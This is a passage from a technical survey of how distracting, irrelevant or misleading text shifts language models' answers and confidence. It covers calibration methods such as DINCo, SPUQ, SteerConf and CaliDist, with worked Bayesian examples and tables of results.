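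GPT-4o answered about 1,520 SimpleQA questions correctly without options, but failed to answer 137 of them (about 9%) correctly when it saw the options. For GPT-4o-mini and LLaMA-3-8B, the share was about 30% each.

The two denominators can give opposite impressions. For example, two models could each lose 10% of their right answers and correct 60% of their wrong ones when they see the options.

| Per 1,000 questions | Weaker model | Stronger model |
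|---|---|---|
| Right without options | 100 | 800 |
| Right to wrong | 10 | 80 |
| Wrong to right | 540 | 120 |
| Losses as a share of changed answers | 1.8% | 40% |
| Losses as a share of right answers | 10% | 10% |

The stronger model looks far more distractible in the fourth row only because it started with more correct answers, so more of its answers could become wrong and fewer could be corrected.

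The first version of Chhikara's paper concluded that larger models are more prone to distraction. The recomputed rates on SimpleQA suggest the opposite. The share of its right answers that GPT-4o lost was less than a third of the share that the two smaller models lost. I wouldn't generalize from this, because the models differ in more than size. Also, on such hard questions, a small model's few right answers probably include more lucky guesses, which it would easily lose on a second attempt.

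Some of the losses might also have occurred if the models had answered the open questions twice. On the other hand, 9% could greatly understate how often misleading text would sway GPT-4o, because the options in this experiment always included the right answer. A model that switched from "Loire" to a wrong option did so even though the list repeated its correct answer.

### Considering alternatives helps people

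People tend to be overconfident partly because they look for evidence that supports the answer they have chosen and overlook evidence against it. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) tested this explanation by asking people to write down reasons for and against each of two possible answers to a question. According to *Known Unknowns* (2015), prompting people to consider the alternative in this way reduces overconfidence, and so does appointing a team member to argue for the other side.

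Two-answer questions show the right answer from the start. The exercise only adds thinking about the other answer, so better calibration can't come from being shown the right answer, as it can in Chhikara's experiment.

The remedy doesn't always work for people either. In *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), some lawyers had to give reasons why they might not achieve their goals in a case, but their calibration did not improve.

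### Making a model rate its own alternatives

Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, apply the idea to language models without supplying the right answer. Their method, DINCo (Distractor-Normalized Coherence), has the model produce alternatives to its own answer and rate its confidence in each one separately. If the model also gives the alternatives high confidence, DINCo lowers the confidence score for the original answer.

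In one of their examples, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, was asked how many years a certain scholar served as Mufti of Tunisia. The correct answer is three, but the model answered "2" with 100% confidence. When asked about other numbers one at a time, it also stated 100% confidence in 1, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and 80% in 5 and 10. At most one of these answers can be right, so the original 100% is almost no evidence that "2" is correct.

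Wang and Stengel-Eskin call this suggestibility. When a model knows little about a subject, the mere presence of a claim in the prompt may raise its confidence in that claim. They assume that this inflates all the competing answers to a question by roughly the same factor, so that dividing by the total removes it. If f(c) is the model's confidence in claim c, the corrected confidence in the original answer c₀ is

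$$f'(c_0)=\frac{f(c_0)}{\beta},\qquad \beta=\max\Bigl(1,\;f(c_0)+\sum_{c}f(c)\,u(c)\,k(c)\Bigr).$$

The sum runs over the alternatives. The weight u(c) is low when an alternative repeats another, and k(c) is low when the alternative doesn't contradict the original answer. Both weights come from a small separate language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. For the Mufti question, β is 9.56, so the confidence falls from 1.00 to 0.10. Because β is never below 1, this step can lower confidence but not raise it.

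Correcting Qwen3-8B's confidence on TriviaQA improved its ECE from 0.240 to 0.171 with the weights, but worsened it to 0.358 without them.

Rating each answer in a separate prompt also matters. If one prompt lists all the candidates, the model can make the numbers add up to 100% by simple arithmetic, which hides the inconsistency. On TriviaQA, four small models had an average ECE of 0.320 when asked for ten guesses with probabilities in a single response, compared with 0.160 when they rated each answer separately and the ratings were divided by their total.

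The last step averages the corrected confidence with agreement among repeated samples. The two signals often differ. For only 592 of 1,000 questions, Qwen3-8B's most likely answer was also the one it rated highest.

### Does it work?

Wang and Stengel-Eskin first checked whether models are more suggestible when they know less. They had Qwen3-8B rate its confidence in each of ten candidate answers to 1,000 TriviaQA questions. Its total confidence across the ten candidates was higher, on average, for questions it had answered wrongly, and the same was true of GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA. But the totals also exceeded 1 for many questions answered correctly, and were near 0 for some answered wrongly.

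In the main comparison, the models answered "Yes" or "No" when asked whether an answer was correct, and the confidence was the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". DINCo used five alternatives and five samples. The first four models answered TriviaQA questions, and the last two answered SimpleQA questions.

| Model | ECE, answer rated alone | ECE, agreement | ECE, DINCo | AUROC, answer rated alone | AUROC, agreement | AUROC, DINCo |
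|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.240 | 0.236 | 0.097 | 0.817 | 0.785 | 0.879 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.387 | 0.233 | 0.177 | 0.720 | 0.780 | 0.835 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.189 | 0.065 | 0.044 | 0.826 | 0.808 | 0.864 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.300 | 0.303 | 0.121 | 0.702 | 0.713 | 0.817 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.547 | 0.220 | 0.089 | 0.644 | 0.750 | 0.786 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.409 | 0.170 | 0.088 | 0.617 | 0.748 | 0.762 |

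These gains are stronger evidence of better confidence estimates than the ones in Chhikara's experiment, because the answers and their accuracy stay the same and only a change in confidence can lower the ECE. AUROC also improved. Taking more samples does not achieve the same result. For Qwen3-8B, agreement among 100 samples was still worse calibrated than DINCo with a budget of ten.

DINCo's results are weaker when the model's token probabilities are unavailable, as they are for many users of commercial models. For this case, Wang and Stengel-Eskin asked GPT-4.1 to list alternatives and give a percentage for each. DINCo had a better ECE than agreement (0.161 versus 0.220) but a worse AUROC (0.605 versus 0.750), so a developer who wants to discard doubtful answers would be better off with agreement here.

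When token probabilities were available, the probability of the answer itself separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than DINCo did for both commercial models, with AUROCs of 0.800 and 0.773. Differences this small may depend on the setup. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) measured token-probability confidence for the same answers after different prompts, using five open models and four datasets. The average AUROC was 0.568 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.757 when it followed the prompt that had produced it.

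### Where the correction falls short

Another experiment by Kim and Kang supports suggestibility but casts doubt on the assumption of equal inflation. They gave models, including Qwen3.5-9B, either a correct answer or another model's plausible mistake, and had them write only the probability that it was correct. The probabilities barely distinguished correct answers from mistakes, and models tended to give higher probabilities to wrong answers that matched their own.

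If a model inflates its confidence in its own answer more than in the alternatives, dividing by the total doesn't fully correct the inflation. Suppose the proper confidence is 0.30 for the model's answer and 0.70 for all the alternatives together. If the model triples the first and doubles the second, the values become 0.90 and 1.40, and the corrected confidence is 0.90/2.30, or 0.39, which is still above 0.30.

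A false belief is harder to detect than ignorance. A model that gives high confidence to a common misconception will give low confidence to the alternatives, so the total stays near 1 and the method has almost no effect. Wang and Stengel-Eskin recognise that confident mistakes would not produce the higher totals they were looking for.

A persuasive false passage could have the same effect. A model that knows nothing about French rivers might rate the Loire at 0.9 and the Seine and the Rhône at 0.8 each, and the correction would lower its confidence in the Loire to 0.36. After reading that the Seine is the longest river in France, it might rate the Seine at 0.95, the Loire at 0.05 and the others at 0. These ratings already add up to 1, so the correction would leave the wrong answer at 0.95. Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested questions without accompanying passages, so their results don't show how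 often this would happen.

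## How can one measure whether confidence ignores what it should ignore?

Bayes' rule gives a standard for judging whether a model's confidence moved too far after a distractor. Under this rule, confidence must stay the same after an irrelevant sentence but may change after some misleading text.

### How far a rational reader would move

Suppose the Loire and the Seine are the only candidates for the longest river in France, and a reader gives the Loire a probability of 0.90, which is odds of 9 to 1. Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by a likelihood ratio. This is the probability of seeing the added text t if the Loire is the right answer, divided by the probability of seeing it if the Seine is:

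$$\frac{P(\text{Loire}\mid t)}{P(\text{Seine}\mid t)}=\frac{P(\text{Loire})}{P(\text{Seine})}\times\frac{P(t\mid \text{Loire})}{P(t\mid \text{Seine})}$$

The sentence about the town library is equally likely whether the right answer is the Loire or the Seine, so its ratio is 1 and the reader's confidence in the Loire stays at 0.90. Now suppose an expert who is right 70% of the time says the answer is the Seine. The expert would say this 30% of the time if the right answer were the Loire and 70% of the time if it were the Seine. The ratio is 0.3/0.7, which lowers the odds from 9 to 3.86 and the reader's confidence from 0.90 to 0.79.

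| Confidence in the Loire beforehand | After the library sentence | After one expert names the Seine | After two independent experts name it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

A reader who starts at 0.60 should switch to the Seine, even though that answer is wrong. An answer flip is therefore not always a mistake in reasoning, and a model that never flipped would ignore the expert's advice in the many cases where that advice is right.

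The last column holds only if the experts judge independently. If the second merely repeats the first, the repetition has a ratio of 1, and the reader's confidence should stay at the value for one expert. The same applies to two web pages that copied a false figure from the same source.

The same advice should lower the reader's confidence more when there are more candidates. Suppose that the Rhône and the Garonne are also possible, that the reader divides the remaining 0.10 equally among the three rivals, and that the expert, when wrong, is equally likely to name any of the wrong rivers. The expert would then name the Seine only 10% of the time when the Loire is right, so the advice should lower the reader's confidence in the Loire to 0.75 instead of 0.79.

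For most misleading text, the rule gives only the direction in which confidence should change, because nobody knows how reliable a typical passage from a web search is. It gives the exact size of the change for irrelevant text and for sources whose accuracy the prompt states, such as the fictitious adviser in the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues.

### Five axioms for retrieved documents

*Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) proposes five axioms that compare a model's uncertainty before and after it receives a retrieved document. Higher uncertainty means lower confidence.

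| Axiom | Model's answer | Document | What uncertainty should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Positively consistent | Stays the same | Supports the answer | Fall |
| 2. Negatively consistent | Stays the same | Contradicts the answer | Rise |
| 3. Positively changed | Changes | Supports the new answer, contradicts the old one | Be lower for the new answer |
| 4. Negatively changed | Changes | Supports the old answer, contradicts the new one | Be higher for the new answer |
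| 5. Neutrally consistent | Stays the same | Has no bearing on the question | Stay about the same |

Axioms 1, 2 and 5 correspond to likelihood ratios above, below and equal to 1. Axioms 3 and 4 rest on a stronger assumption, that a right answer always has lower uncertainty than a wrong one. Calibrated confidence cannot satisfy this for every pair of answers, because some answers given 0.7 confidence are wrong and some given 0.6 are right. It is more sensible to expect these two axioms to hold on average.

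The axioms also assume that the document is true and doesn't contradict itself, so they don't cover false passages, and applying them to such passages leads to contradictions. Suppose a model switches from "Loire" to "Seine" after reading the false passage about the Seine. Soudani and colleagues have two ways of deciding which axiom applies. If they compare the answers with the correct answer, axiom 4 applies, and uncertainty should rise. If they use a language model to compare the answers with the document, axiom 3 applies, and uncertainty should fall.

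The study tested seven uncertainty scores on Llama2-chat 7B and Mistral-7B, two small, older open models, with questions from three datasets. Some scores use token probabilities. Others, such as EigV, use the agreement among ten sampled answers. EigV is roughly the number of distinct answers in the sample. These are averages for PopQA, a set of factual questions.

| Model and score | No document | Irrelevant document | Relevant document |
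|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, entropy from token probabilities | 1.29 | 1.11 | 0.34 |
| Llama 2, EigV | 4.25 | 2.28 | 1.17 |
| Mistral, entropy from token probabilities | 1.51 | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Mistral, EigV | 4.18 | 1.08 | 1.08 |

An irrelevant document lowered uncertainty on every score. By EigV, it made Mistral as certain as a relevant document did. This fits the finding by Liu and colleagues that irrelevant passages raised stated confidence, even though the models and the measures of confidence were different. (One possible reason for Mistral's result is that it gave the same refusal each time, such as saying that the document doesn't contain the answer. Ten identical refusals would count as perfect agreement.)

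The uncertainty scores mostly failed axioms 2 and 4, falling where they should have risen. When Llama 2 went from a right to a wrong PopQA answer after receiving documents from the Contriever search program, EigV dropped from 2.56 to 1.41. All the scores satisfied axioms 1 and 3, but this means little when uncertainty falls after almost any document.

Axiom 5 tests only questions on which the model's answer stays the same. For PopQA questions on which Llama 2 kept its answer after an irrelevant document, entropy rose slightly, from 0.897 to 0.909. Across all PopQA questions it fell, so the fall must have come from the questions on which the answer changed. Given the irrelevant document, Llama 2 switched some of its answers to ones it was more certain of. Axiom 5 can't detect this because it excludes those questions.

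The criterion for passing axiom 5 is also questionable. Soudani and colleagues count a score as stable if its change is not statistically significant. The small rise in entropy just mentioned was significant, so entropy failed on PopQA. Another score, Deg, rose by about a fifth, from 0.256 to 0.309, but passed because the change was not significant. A better test would set a tolerance in advance and check whether the change stays within it.

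They also propose a correction that multiplies the uncertainty U by a factor based on the document. Let E be how closely the new answer matches the old one, and let R be how well the document supports each answer, both from 0 to 1. The most successful version uses a small fact-checking model, MiniCheck, to estimate R:

$$U'=\bigl(1.20-0.05\,E-0.05\,R_{\text{old}}-0.90\,R_{\text{new}}\bigr)\,U$$

With Contriever's documents, this correction raised Llama 2's AUROC on Natural Questions from 0.675 to 0.759 for one of the entropy scores. But the formula relies on the document being true. If a false passage fully supports "Seine" and the model switches to that answer, E and R_old are 0 and R_new is 1, so the correction cuts the uncertainty to 30% of its original value. If the document is irrelevant and the answer stays the same, the correction raises uncertainty by 15%, although under axiom 5 it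 should not change. Soudani and colleagues did not test axiom 5 on the corrected scores.

### Robustness, stability and sensitivity

The three measures by Xia and colleagues need neither a document nor the correct answer. Robustness measures whether the model's confidence in an answer stays the same when the wording of the prompt changes. Stability measures whether answers with the same meaning get the same confidence, and sensitivity measures whether answers with different meanings get different confidence.

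For question i, let σ be the standard deviation of the confidences, taken either over the prompt wordings or over equivalent answers. With N questions,

$$\text{robustness}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(1-\sigma_i^{\text{prompts}}\bigr),\qquad \text{stability}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(1-\sigma_i^{\text{answers}}\bigr).$$

For sensitivity, they sample ten answers to each question and group them by meaning. Let A be the largest group and B the smallest, and let Δ be the average absolute difference in confidence over all pairs with one answer from each group. Then

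$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl|\Delta(A_i,B_i)-\Delta(A_i,A_i)\bigr|.$$

The second term subtracts the variation that exists among equivalent answers anyway.

Suppose one question has four wordings and four sampled answers. The confidence in "Loire" is 0.90, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.80 under the four wordings. The standard deviation is 0.05, so robustness is 0.95. Three of the sampled answers have the same meaning, with confidences of 0.90 for "Loire", 0.80 for "the Loire" and 0.70 for "It's the Loire". Their standard deviation is 0.08, so stability is 0.92. The fourth answer, "Seine", has a confidence of 0.60. This differs from the confidences of the three Loire answers by 0.20 on average, and those differ from each other by 0.09 on average (counting each answer's comparison with itself), so sensitivity is 0.20 − 0.09 = 0.11.

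| Confidence method | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| Always 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Always 0.90 for the Loire and 0.10 for the Seine | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Always 0.10 for the Loire and 0.90 for the Seine | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

A method that always gives the same confidence gets a perfect score on two of the three measures and does badly only on sensitivity. The last row shows that a method with its confidences reversed scores as well as a good one, because none of the measures uses the correct answer.

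A model can score perfectly on stability and sensitivity while being confident in a wrong answer. Xia and colleagues report a case in which a 70-billion-parameter Llama model was asked which lens is thicker at the edges than in the middle. It stated a confidence of 1.00 in "Convex" and 0.00 in the correct answers, "Concave" and "Concave lens", which earned it a perfect 1.00 on both measures. These measures therefore have to be used alongside AUROC.

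The metrics also have different minimums. The standard deviation of numbers between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.5, so robustness and stability can't fall below 0.5, whereas sensitivity can be 0. A reader might therefore take a robustness of 0.50 for a middling score when it is the worst possible. A 123-billion-parameter Mistral model got that score when asked in ten wordings to name the element with the symbol Ti. Its answers were all equivalent, but its stated confidence was 1.00 for five wordings and 0.00 for the other five.

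### What the benchmark found

Xia and colleagues tested ten confidence methods on eleven models and four sets of factual questions. The table gives results for five of the methods on PopQA, averaged over the models. P(True) is the probability the model gives, when asked, that its answer is true. SAPLMA and P(IK) are classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. SAPLMA uses the activity at the last token of the answer, while P(IK) uses the activity at the last token of the question, before the model answers.

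| Method | ECE | AUROC | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| P(True) | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| SAPLMA | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| P(IK) | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.07 |

The pattern was similar on the other datasets. Across the models, no method averaged below 0.86 for robustness or 0.89 for stability, or above 0.28 for sensitivity. Larger models did slightly better. The results were also similar for GPT-4o, on which only five of the methods could be run.

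P(IK) is a working version of the difficulty-only estimator in Xia and colleagues' simulation, and it has good ECE and AUROC on PopQA. It even ranked best overall when they combined all six measures. That ranking is unhelpful for this topic because P(IK) can't distinguish one answer from another.

Sensitivity was only weakly related to AUROC, with a Kendall's tau of 0.26. (Kendall's tau compares two rankings and runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.) By comparison, ECE and the Brier score had a tau of 0.64. Stability and sensitivity had a tau of −0.80, so the methods that gave similar confidence to equivalent answers mostly did the same for different answers. One would expect this if many methods produce nearly constant confidence.

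The high robustness scores deserve some caution because the benchmark varied only the wording of the instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", and included no misleading content. For verbalized confidence, the model first answered and then received a separate request for its confidence. The ten wordings changed only the instruction to answer. When Xia and colleagues varied the confidence request instead, average robustness fell from 0.986 to 0.913.

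The robustness score also doesn't reflect changes in the answer. For each question, it includes only the wordings that led to the same answer as the default prompt. On average, this kept 88% of the wordings on TriviaQA but only 64% on PopQA, so more than a third of these harmless rewordings changed the answer on PopQA.

One could apply the robustness formula to irrelevant sentences instead of reworded instructions, since both have a likelihood ratio of 1. It would be wrong to apply it to misleading text from a source with some credibility, because the formula would penalise the change in confidence that Bayes' rule requires.

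### Harmless changes beside changed evidence

Dixon (2026) points out in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* that a constant output would look perfectly stable in a test of only harmless changes. Dixon therefore tested harmless changes together with changes that ought to matter.

The scenarios came from a simulation with known probabilities. Each had three possible states and some evidence about which one was true, so Dixon could use Bayes' rule to calculate the exact probability of each state. Dixon tested GPT-4.1-mini (2025) and GPT-4o-mini (2024), which the paper calls "GPT-4.0-mini". Dixon read the probabilities that each model gave to the three permitted answers, then converted them into estimates for the three states with a correction fitted on 240 other scenarios.

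The paraphrase and order tests used 24 scenarios, each run twice. Dixon set a tolerance in advance and counted how often the estimate stayed within it. The tests of irrelevant and contradictory text used 12 scenarios per model, also run twice. For these tests, the table gives the total variation distance between the answer probabilities before and after the change, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

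| Change to the input | Measure | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Within the tolerance | 93.8% | 100% |
| Evidence placed before the definitions of the states | Within the tolerance | 70.8% | 81.3% |
| Irrelevant administrative sentence | Distance moved | 0.047 | 0.072 |
| Contradictory evidence | Distance moved | 0.174 | 0.258 |
| Contradictory evidence | Moved in the right direction | 95.8% | 100% |

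Both models responded to the evidence. Contradictory evidence shifted their estimates more than three times as far as an irrelevant sentence did, but the irrelevant sentence should not have shifted them at all. Reordering the prompt also adds no information, yet it affected the estimates more than rewording did. Removing evidence made both models' estimates clearly worse.

These results are encouraging for small models, but the test for contradiction was easy because Dixon replaced one piece of evidence with whichever alternative changed the exact probabilities most. The paper reports that the estimates moved in the right direction, but not whether they moved by the right amount, and Kumaran and colleagues found the largest errors in the amount. The new evidence was also genuine within the simulation, so a model that passes this test might still believe a false passage. Dixon notes that the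 estimates for the irrelevant sentence are uncertain because there were only 12 scenarios per model.

### The surrounding prompt can reverse a comparison

Dixon also compared two ways of reading a model's opinion on 200 records of financial-market commentary. The states inferred from token probabilities matched the reference in 88.5% of cases, and those inferred from the probabilities the model wrote out matched in 81.5%. Comparisons like this can depend on what text precedes the answer when its token probability is measured.

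Kim and Kang measured the probabilities of the same answers twice, once after the bare question and once after the prompt that had produced the answers. Switching from the bare question to the original prompt shifted the difference in ECE between verbalized and token-probability confidence by 0.287 on average, almost as much as the average size of that difference with the bare question (0.304). In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the switch reversed which method had the better ECE.

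The mean token-probability confidence was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt. A simple example shows how this difference can reverse a verdict. It treats the two values as constants, rounded to 0.15 and 0.73, and assumes that the model always states 90% confidence.

| Accuracy | ECE, stated 0.90 | ECE, token probability 0.15 | ECE, token probability 0.73 |
|---|---|---|---|
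| 70% | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| 30% | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.43 |

At 70% accuracy, whether verbalized confidence is better calibrated than token probability depends on the prompt used to read the token probabilities. At 30%, token probability is better calibrated than verbalized confidence with either prompt, but its calibration is much better after the bare question. Kim and Kang found a corresponding pattern. Token probabilities were usually better calibrated after the original prompt when accuracy was above 50%, but never when it was below 50%.

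The main analysis used open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The shift was at least as large in four larger models, up to Qwen2.5-72B. The shift was small for four of the five models when they chose a lettered option instead of writing an answer, which makes multiple-choice questions a safer format for measuring the effect of distractors on token probabilities.

Most of the shift came from changes to the instruction. Adding a request to give only a short guess, for example, had a much larger effect than moving the label "Answer:" from the end of the question to the start of the reply. If an experimenter adds a distractor and also rewrites the instruction, perhaps to tell the model that it will see some documents, they therefore can't attribute the change in confidence to the distractor.

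### A paired test

These results suggest a test in which each question appears in several versions. All versions have the same instruction and request for confidence, and differ only in one block of text at a fixed place in the prompt.

| Version | Example of the added text | Ideal effect on a confidence of 0.90 in the Loire |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, run twice | None | None; any difference is noise |
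| Irrelevant | "The town library closes at six on Fridays." | None |
| Misleading | "A guide who is right 70% of the time says it's the Seine." | A fall to 0.79 if there are only two options |
| Relevant and true | "An official survey lists the Loire as France's longest river." | A rise |

The irrelevant and misleading texts should have similar lengths, in case more text by itself raises confidence, as Liu and colleagues suspected.

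The flip rate is the share of originally right answers that become wrong. The share of originally wrong answers that become right is also needed, because the two changes can cancel out in overall accuracy. Sampling causes some flips even without a distractor, so the baseline is the flip rate between two runs without one. If 4% of right answers become wrong between those runs and 6% become wrong after an irrelevant sentence is added, the sentence accounts for about 2 percentage points.

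The confidence shift compares the same answer under both inputs. If a is the answer to the clean question q, and d is the distractor,

$$s=c(a\mid q,d)-c(a\mid q).$$

If the model switches from 0.90 confidence in the Loire to 0.90 confidence in the Seine, and there are no other options, s is −0.80. One should report both the average of s and the average of its absolute value, because rises on some questions and falls on others can cancel out in the average of s. Noise inflates the average absolute value, so it should also be compared with the two clean runs. *CaliDist* also uses two measures of instability under distractors, but it uses them to correct confidence.

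Measuring confidence in a fixed answer creates a problem when the model's own answer flips. Kim and Kang found that an answer tends to have a higher token probability under the prompt that produced it than under another prompt. So "Loire" will lose some probability simply because the model no longer chose it. It is best to measure confidence in both "Loire" and "Seine" under both inputs, and to report the shift separately for questions with and without a flip. For verbalized confidence, the experimenter has to supply the answer and ask how likely it is to be right, using exactly the same string each time. When Kim and Kang supplied the standard form of a correct answer instead of an accepted alternative, stated confidence rose by 0.114 on average.

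If the prompt states the source's accuracy and there are two options, one can also check whether confidence changed by the right amount. If the guide is right 70% of the time and advises against the model's answer, the model's log-odds should change by ln(0.3/0.7), or −0.85, according to Bayes' rule. A fall in confidence from 0.90 to 0.60 is a change of −1.79, which is 2.1 times as large as it should be. A ratio of 1 is ideal, and 0 means that the model disregarded the advice. For irrelevant text, the correct change is zero, so the ratio is undefined and one reports the change itself.

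Studies should report ECE separately for each version, using the same bins, alongside AUROC. ECE is a useful supplement because a model can change its confidence by a sensible amount but start from a level that was much too high.

The version with relevant evidence keeps the measure from rewarding a model that ignores all context. It should include questions that the model got wrong in their clean form, so that there is something to correct. Here are invented results for three models, each with a confidence of 0.90 in its clean answers.

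| Result | Immovable model | Easily swayed model | Model near the Bayesian standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers flipped by irrelevant text | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Mean shift after irrelevant text | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.00 |
| Right answers flipped by the guide | 0% | 55% | 0% |
| Mean shift after the guide's advice | 0.00 | −0.50 | −0.11 |
| Wrong answers corrected by relevant evidence | 0% | 95% | 95% |

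A test that uses only irrelevant text cannot distinguish a model whose confidence never changes from the best model. Also counting how often each model changes its answer after the guide's advice would not separate them. They differ only in how far their confidence shifts and in how they respond to relevant evidence.

The test needs a fair number of questions. If 5% of 200 right answers flip, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, which is too wide to distinguish a flip rate of 5% from one of 7%. Measuring confidence by agreement also requires many samples for every version of every question. With five runs per question and 20 samples per run, a full test would take 100 responses per question.

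## Can a model's reaction to distractors be used to correct its confidence?

A model that drops its answer as soon as someone suggests another is more likely to have been wrong in the first place, so its reaction can improve a confidence estimate. *CaliDist*, by Jawad and Caragea (2026), presents a method based on this idea and reports that it lowers average ECE from 0.23 to 0.07. However, the evidence for a large benefit is weaker than this result suggests. For one of the models, giving every answer the same lower confidence, without using any distractors, would have achieved about nine tenths of the improvement in the Brier score.

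### Why a flip can reveal a mistake

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and then changes 20% of its correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones when it is shown a different suggested answer to each question.

| Reaction | Right at first | Wrong at first | Share right at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its answer | 56 | 12 | 82% |
| Changes its answer | 14 | 18 | 44% |

Seeing how the model responds to the suggestions lets one assign a confidence of 0.82 to the answers it kept and 0.44 to the rest. Without the suggestions, the best choice would be 0.70 for every answer.

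This works only because right and wrong answers flip at different rates. If the suggestions flipped 95% of the right answers and 98% of the wrong ones, 69% of the flipped answers would have been right, and a flip would be almost no evidence of a mistake. In the experiment by Dutta and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B changed nearly all of its right answers when a user pressured it, so its reaction to such strong pressure would do little to help find its mistakes. The method also gives no information about a model that never changes its answers.

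Wang and Stengel-Eskin found that models were, on average, more suggestible on questions they got wrong. This could be because the models know less about those questions. But when a model's answer is wrong, the suggested alternative may be right, and on a yes-or-no question it always is. The model may then be accepting a correct suggestion rather than being misled by a distractor. In either case the flip helps to correct the model's confidence, but it isn't a pure measure of how distractible the model is.

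The reaction must also provide information that the original confidence doesn't. When a reader who follows Bayes' rule hears an expert disagree, the drop in confidence depends only on the starting confidence and the expert's accuracy, so observing it would add nothing. Language models' reactions are informative because their confidence is often a poor guide to how stable their answers are. For example, Xu and colleagues found facts with perfect agreement but very different resistance to peers. The method should help most when a model's confidence is always close to 1.

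### Rewording, caution and wrong hints

One way to provoke a reaction is to change things that shouldn't matter. *SPUQ* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) paraphrases the question, adds filler such as extra question marks, or replaces the system message, a general instruction such as "You are a helpful assistant". It also varies the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words.

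In their example, GPT-3 was asked whether Jay-Z will reach the age of 60 before Kendrick Lamar. It answered "No", which is wrong, and gave that answer a probability of 92%. Asking the identical question again would mostly produce "No" again. But over four paraphrases the model answered "Yes" twice and "No" twice, with probabilities between 83% and 97%. SPUQ calculates confidence in the original answer y₀ from its similarity s to the answers yᵢ under the changed prompts:

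$$c=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,s(y_0,y_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i}$$

The weight w is higher for prompts that stay closer to the original wording. With equal weights, two matches out of four give a confidence of 0.50. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that plain resampling mainly captures aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the natural variety of possible outputs. Changing the prompt adds information about epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge.

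Gao and colleagues report that SPUQ halved ECE on average compared with existing methods, across five models from the GPT-3 to GPT-4 generation. They chose the type of perturbation and the temperature separately for each model and dataset, using 30 labelled examples. Some of the gain probably has little to do with rewording, since they also found that raising the temperature alone lowers ECE. A higher temperature makes the samples disagree more often, which reduces an overconfident model's confidence whether or not the disagreement reflects anything about the question.

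Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SteerConf*, leave the question alone and change the instruction about confidence. They ask each question five times, with instructions ranging from "very cautious" to "very confident", and combine the results:

$$c=\mu_c\times\kappa_{\text{ans}}\times\frac{1}{1+\sigma_c/\mu_c}$$

Here μ_c and σ_c are the mean and standard deviation of the five stated confidences, and κ_ans is the share of the five answers that agree with the most common one. Suppose the five confidences are 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0, and four of the five answers agree. The mean is 0.80 and the standard deviation is 0.18, so the combined confidence is 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.82, or 0.52.

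The test is slightly odd because the very cautious prompt tells the model to give most answers low confidence, and a model that obeys is penalized for inconsistency. Still, the method needs no labelled data, and it lowered GPT-3.5's average ECE from 0.418 to 0.207. It made Llama 3 70B's calibration worse on two of the datasets when the model answered without step-by-step reasoning, with ECE on business ethics questions rising from 0.150 to 0.265.

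CCPS, a 2025 method by Khanmohammadi and colleagues, perturbs the model's internal representations instead of its input, so people who can access a model only through a chat window can't use it.

Xiong and colleagues had described the earlier method closest to CaliDist. It gives the model misleading hints and checks whether the model keeps its answer. Zhou and colleagues compared it with their own method and with plain resampling. The results are averages over five datasets, with step-by-step reasoning.

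| Method | GPT-3.5 ECE | GPT-3.5 AUROC | Llama 3 ECE | Llama 3 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one answer | 0.250 | 0.564 | 0.122 | 0.565 |
| Misleading hints | 0.173 | 0.696 | 0.135 | 0.703 |
| Plain resampling | 0.187 | 0.730 | 0.139 | 0.652 |
| SteerConf | 0.117 | 0.754 | 0.075 | 0.745 |

Misleading hints clearly improved AUROC, so the models' reactions contained information about which answers were right. But hints were no better than plain resampling overall, separating right answers from wrong ones better in Llama 3 and worse in GPT-3.5. Jawad and Caragea say that existing calibration methods often overlook robustness to distraction, but their main baselines don't include the earlier hint method.

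### How CaliDist works

CaliDist is designed for classification, where the model picks one label from a list, as in a multiple-choice test. For each question:

1. The model gives its answer and a confidence p, from token probabilities or in words.
2. A program writes at least one distractor for every label that the model did not choose. A question with four options gets three distractors, or six if there are two per label.
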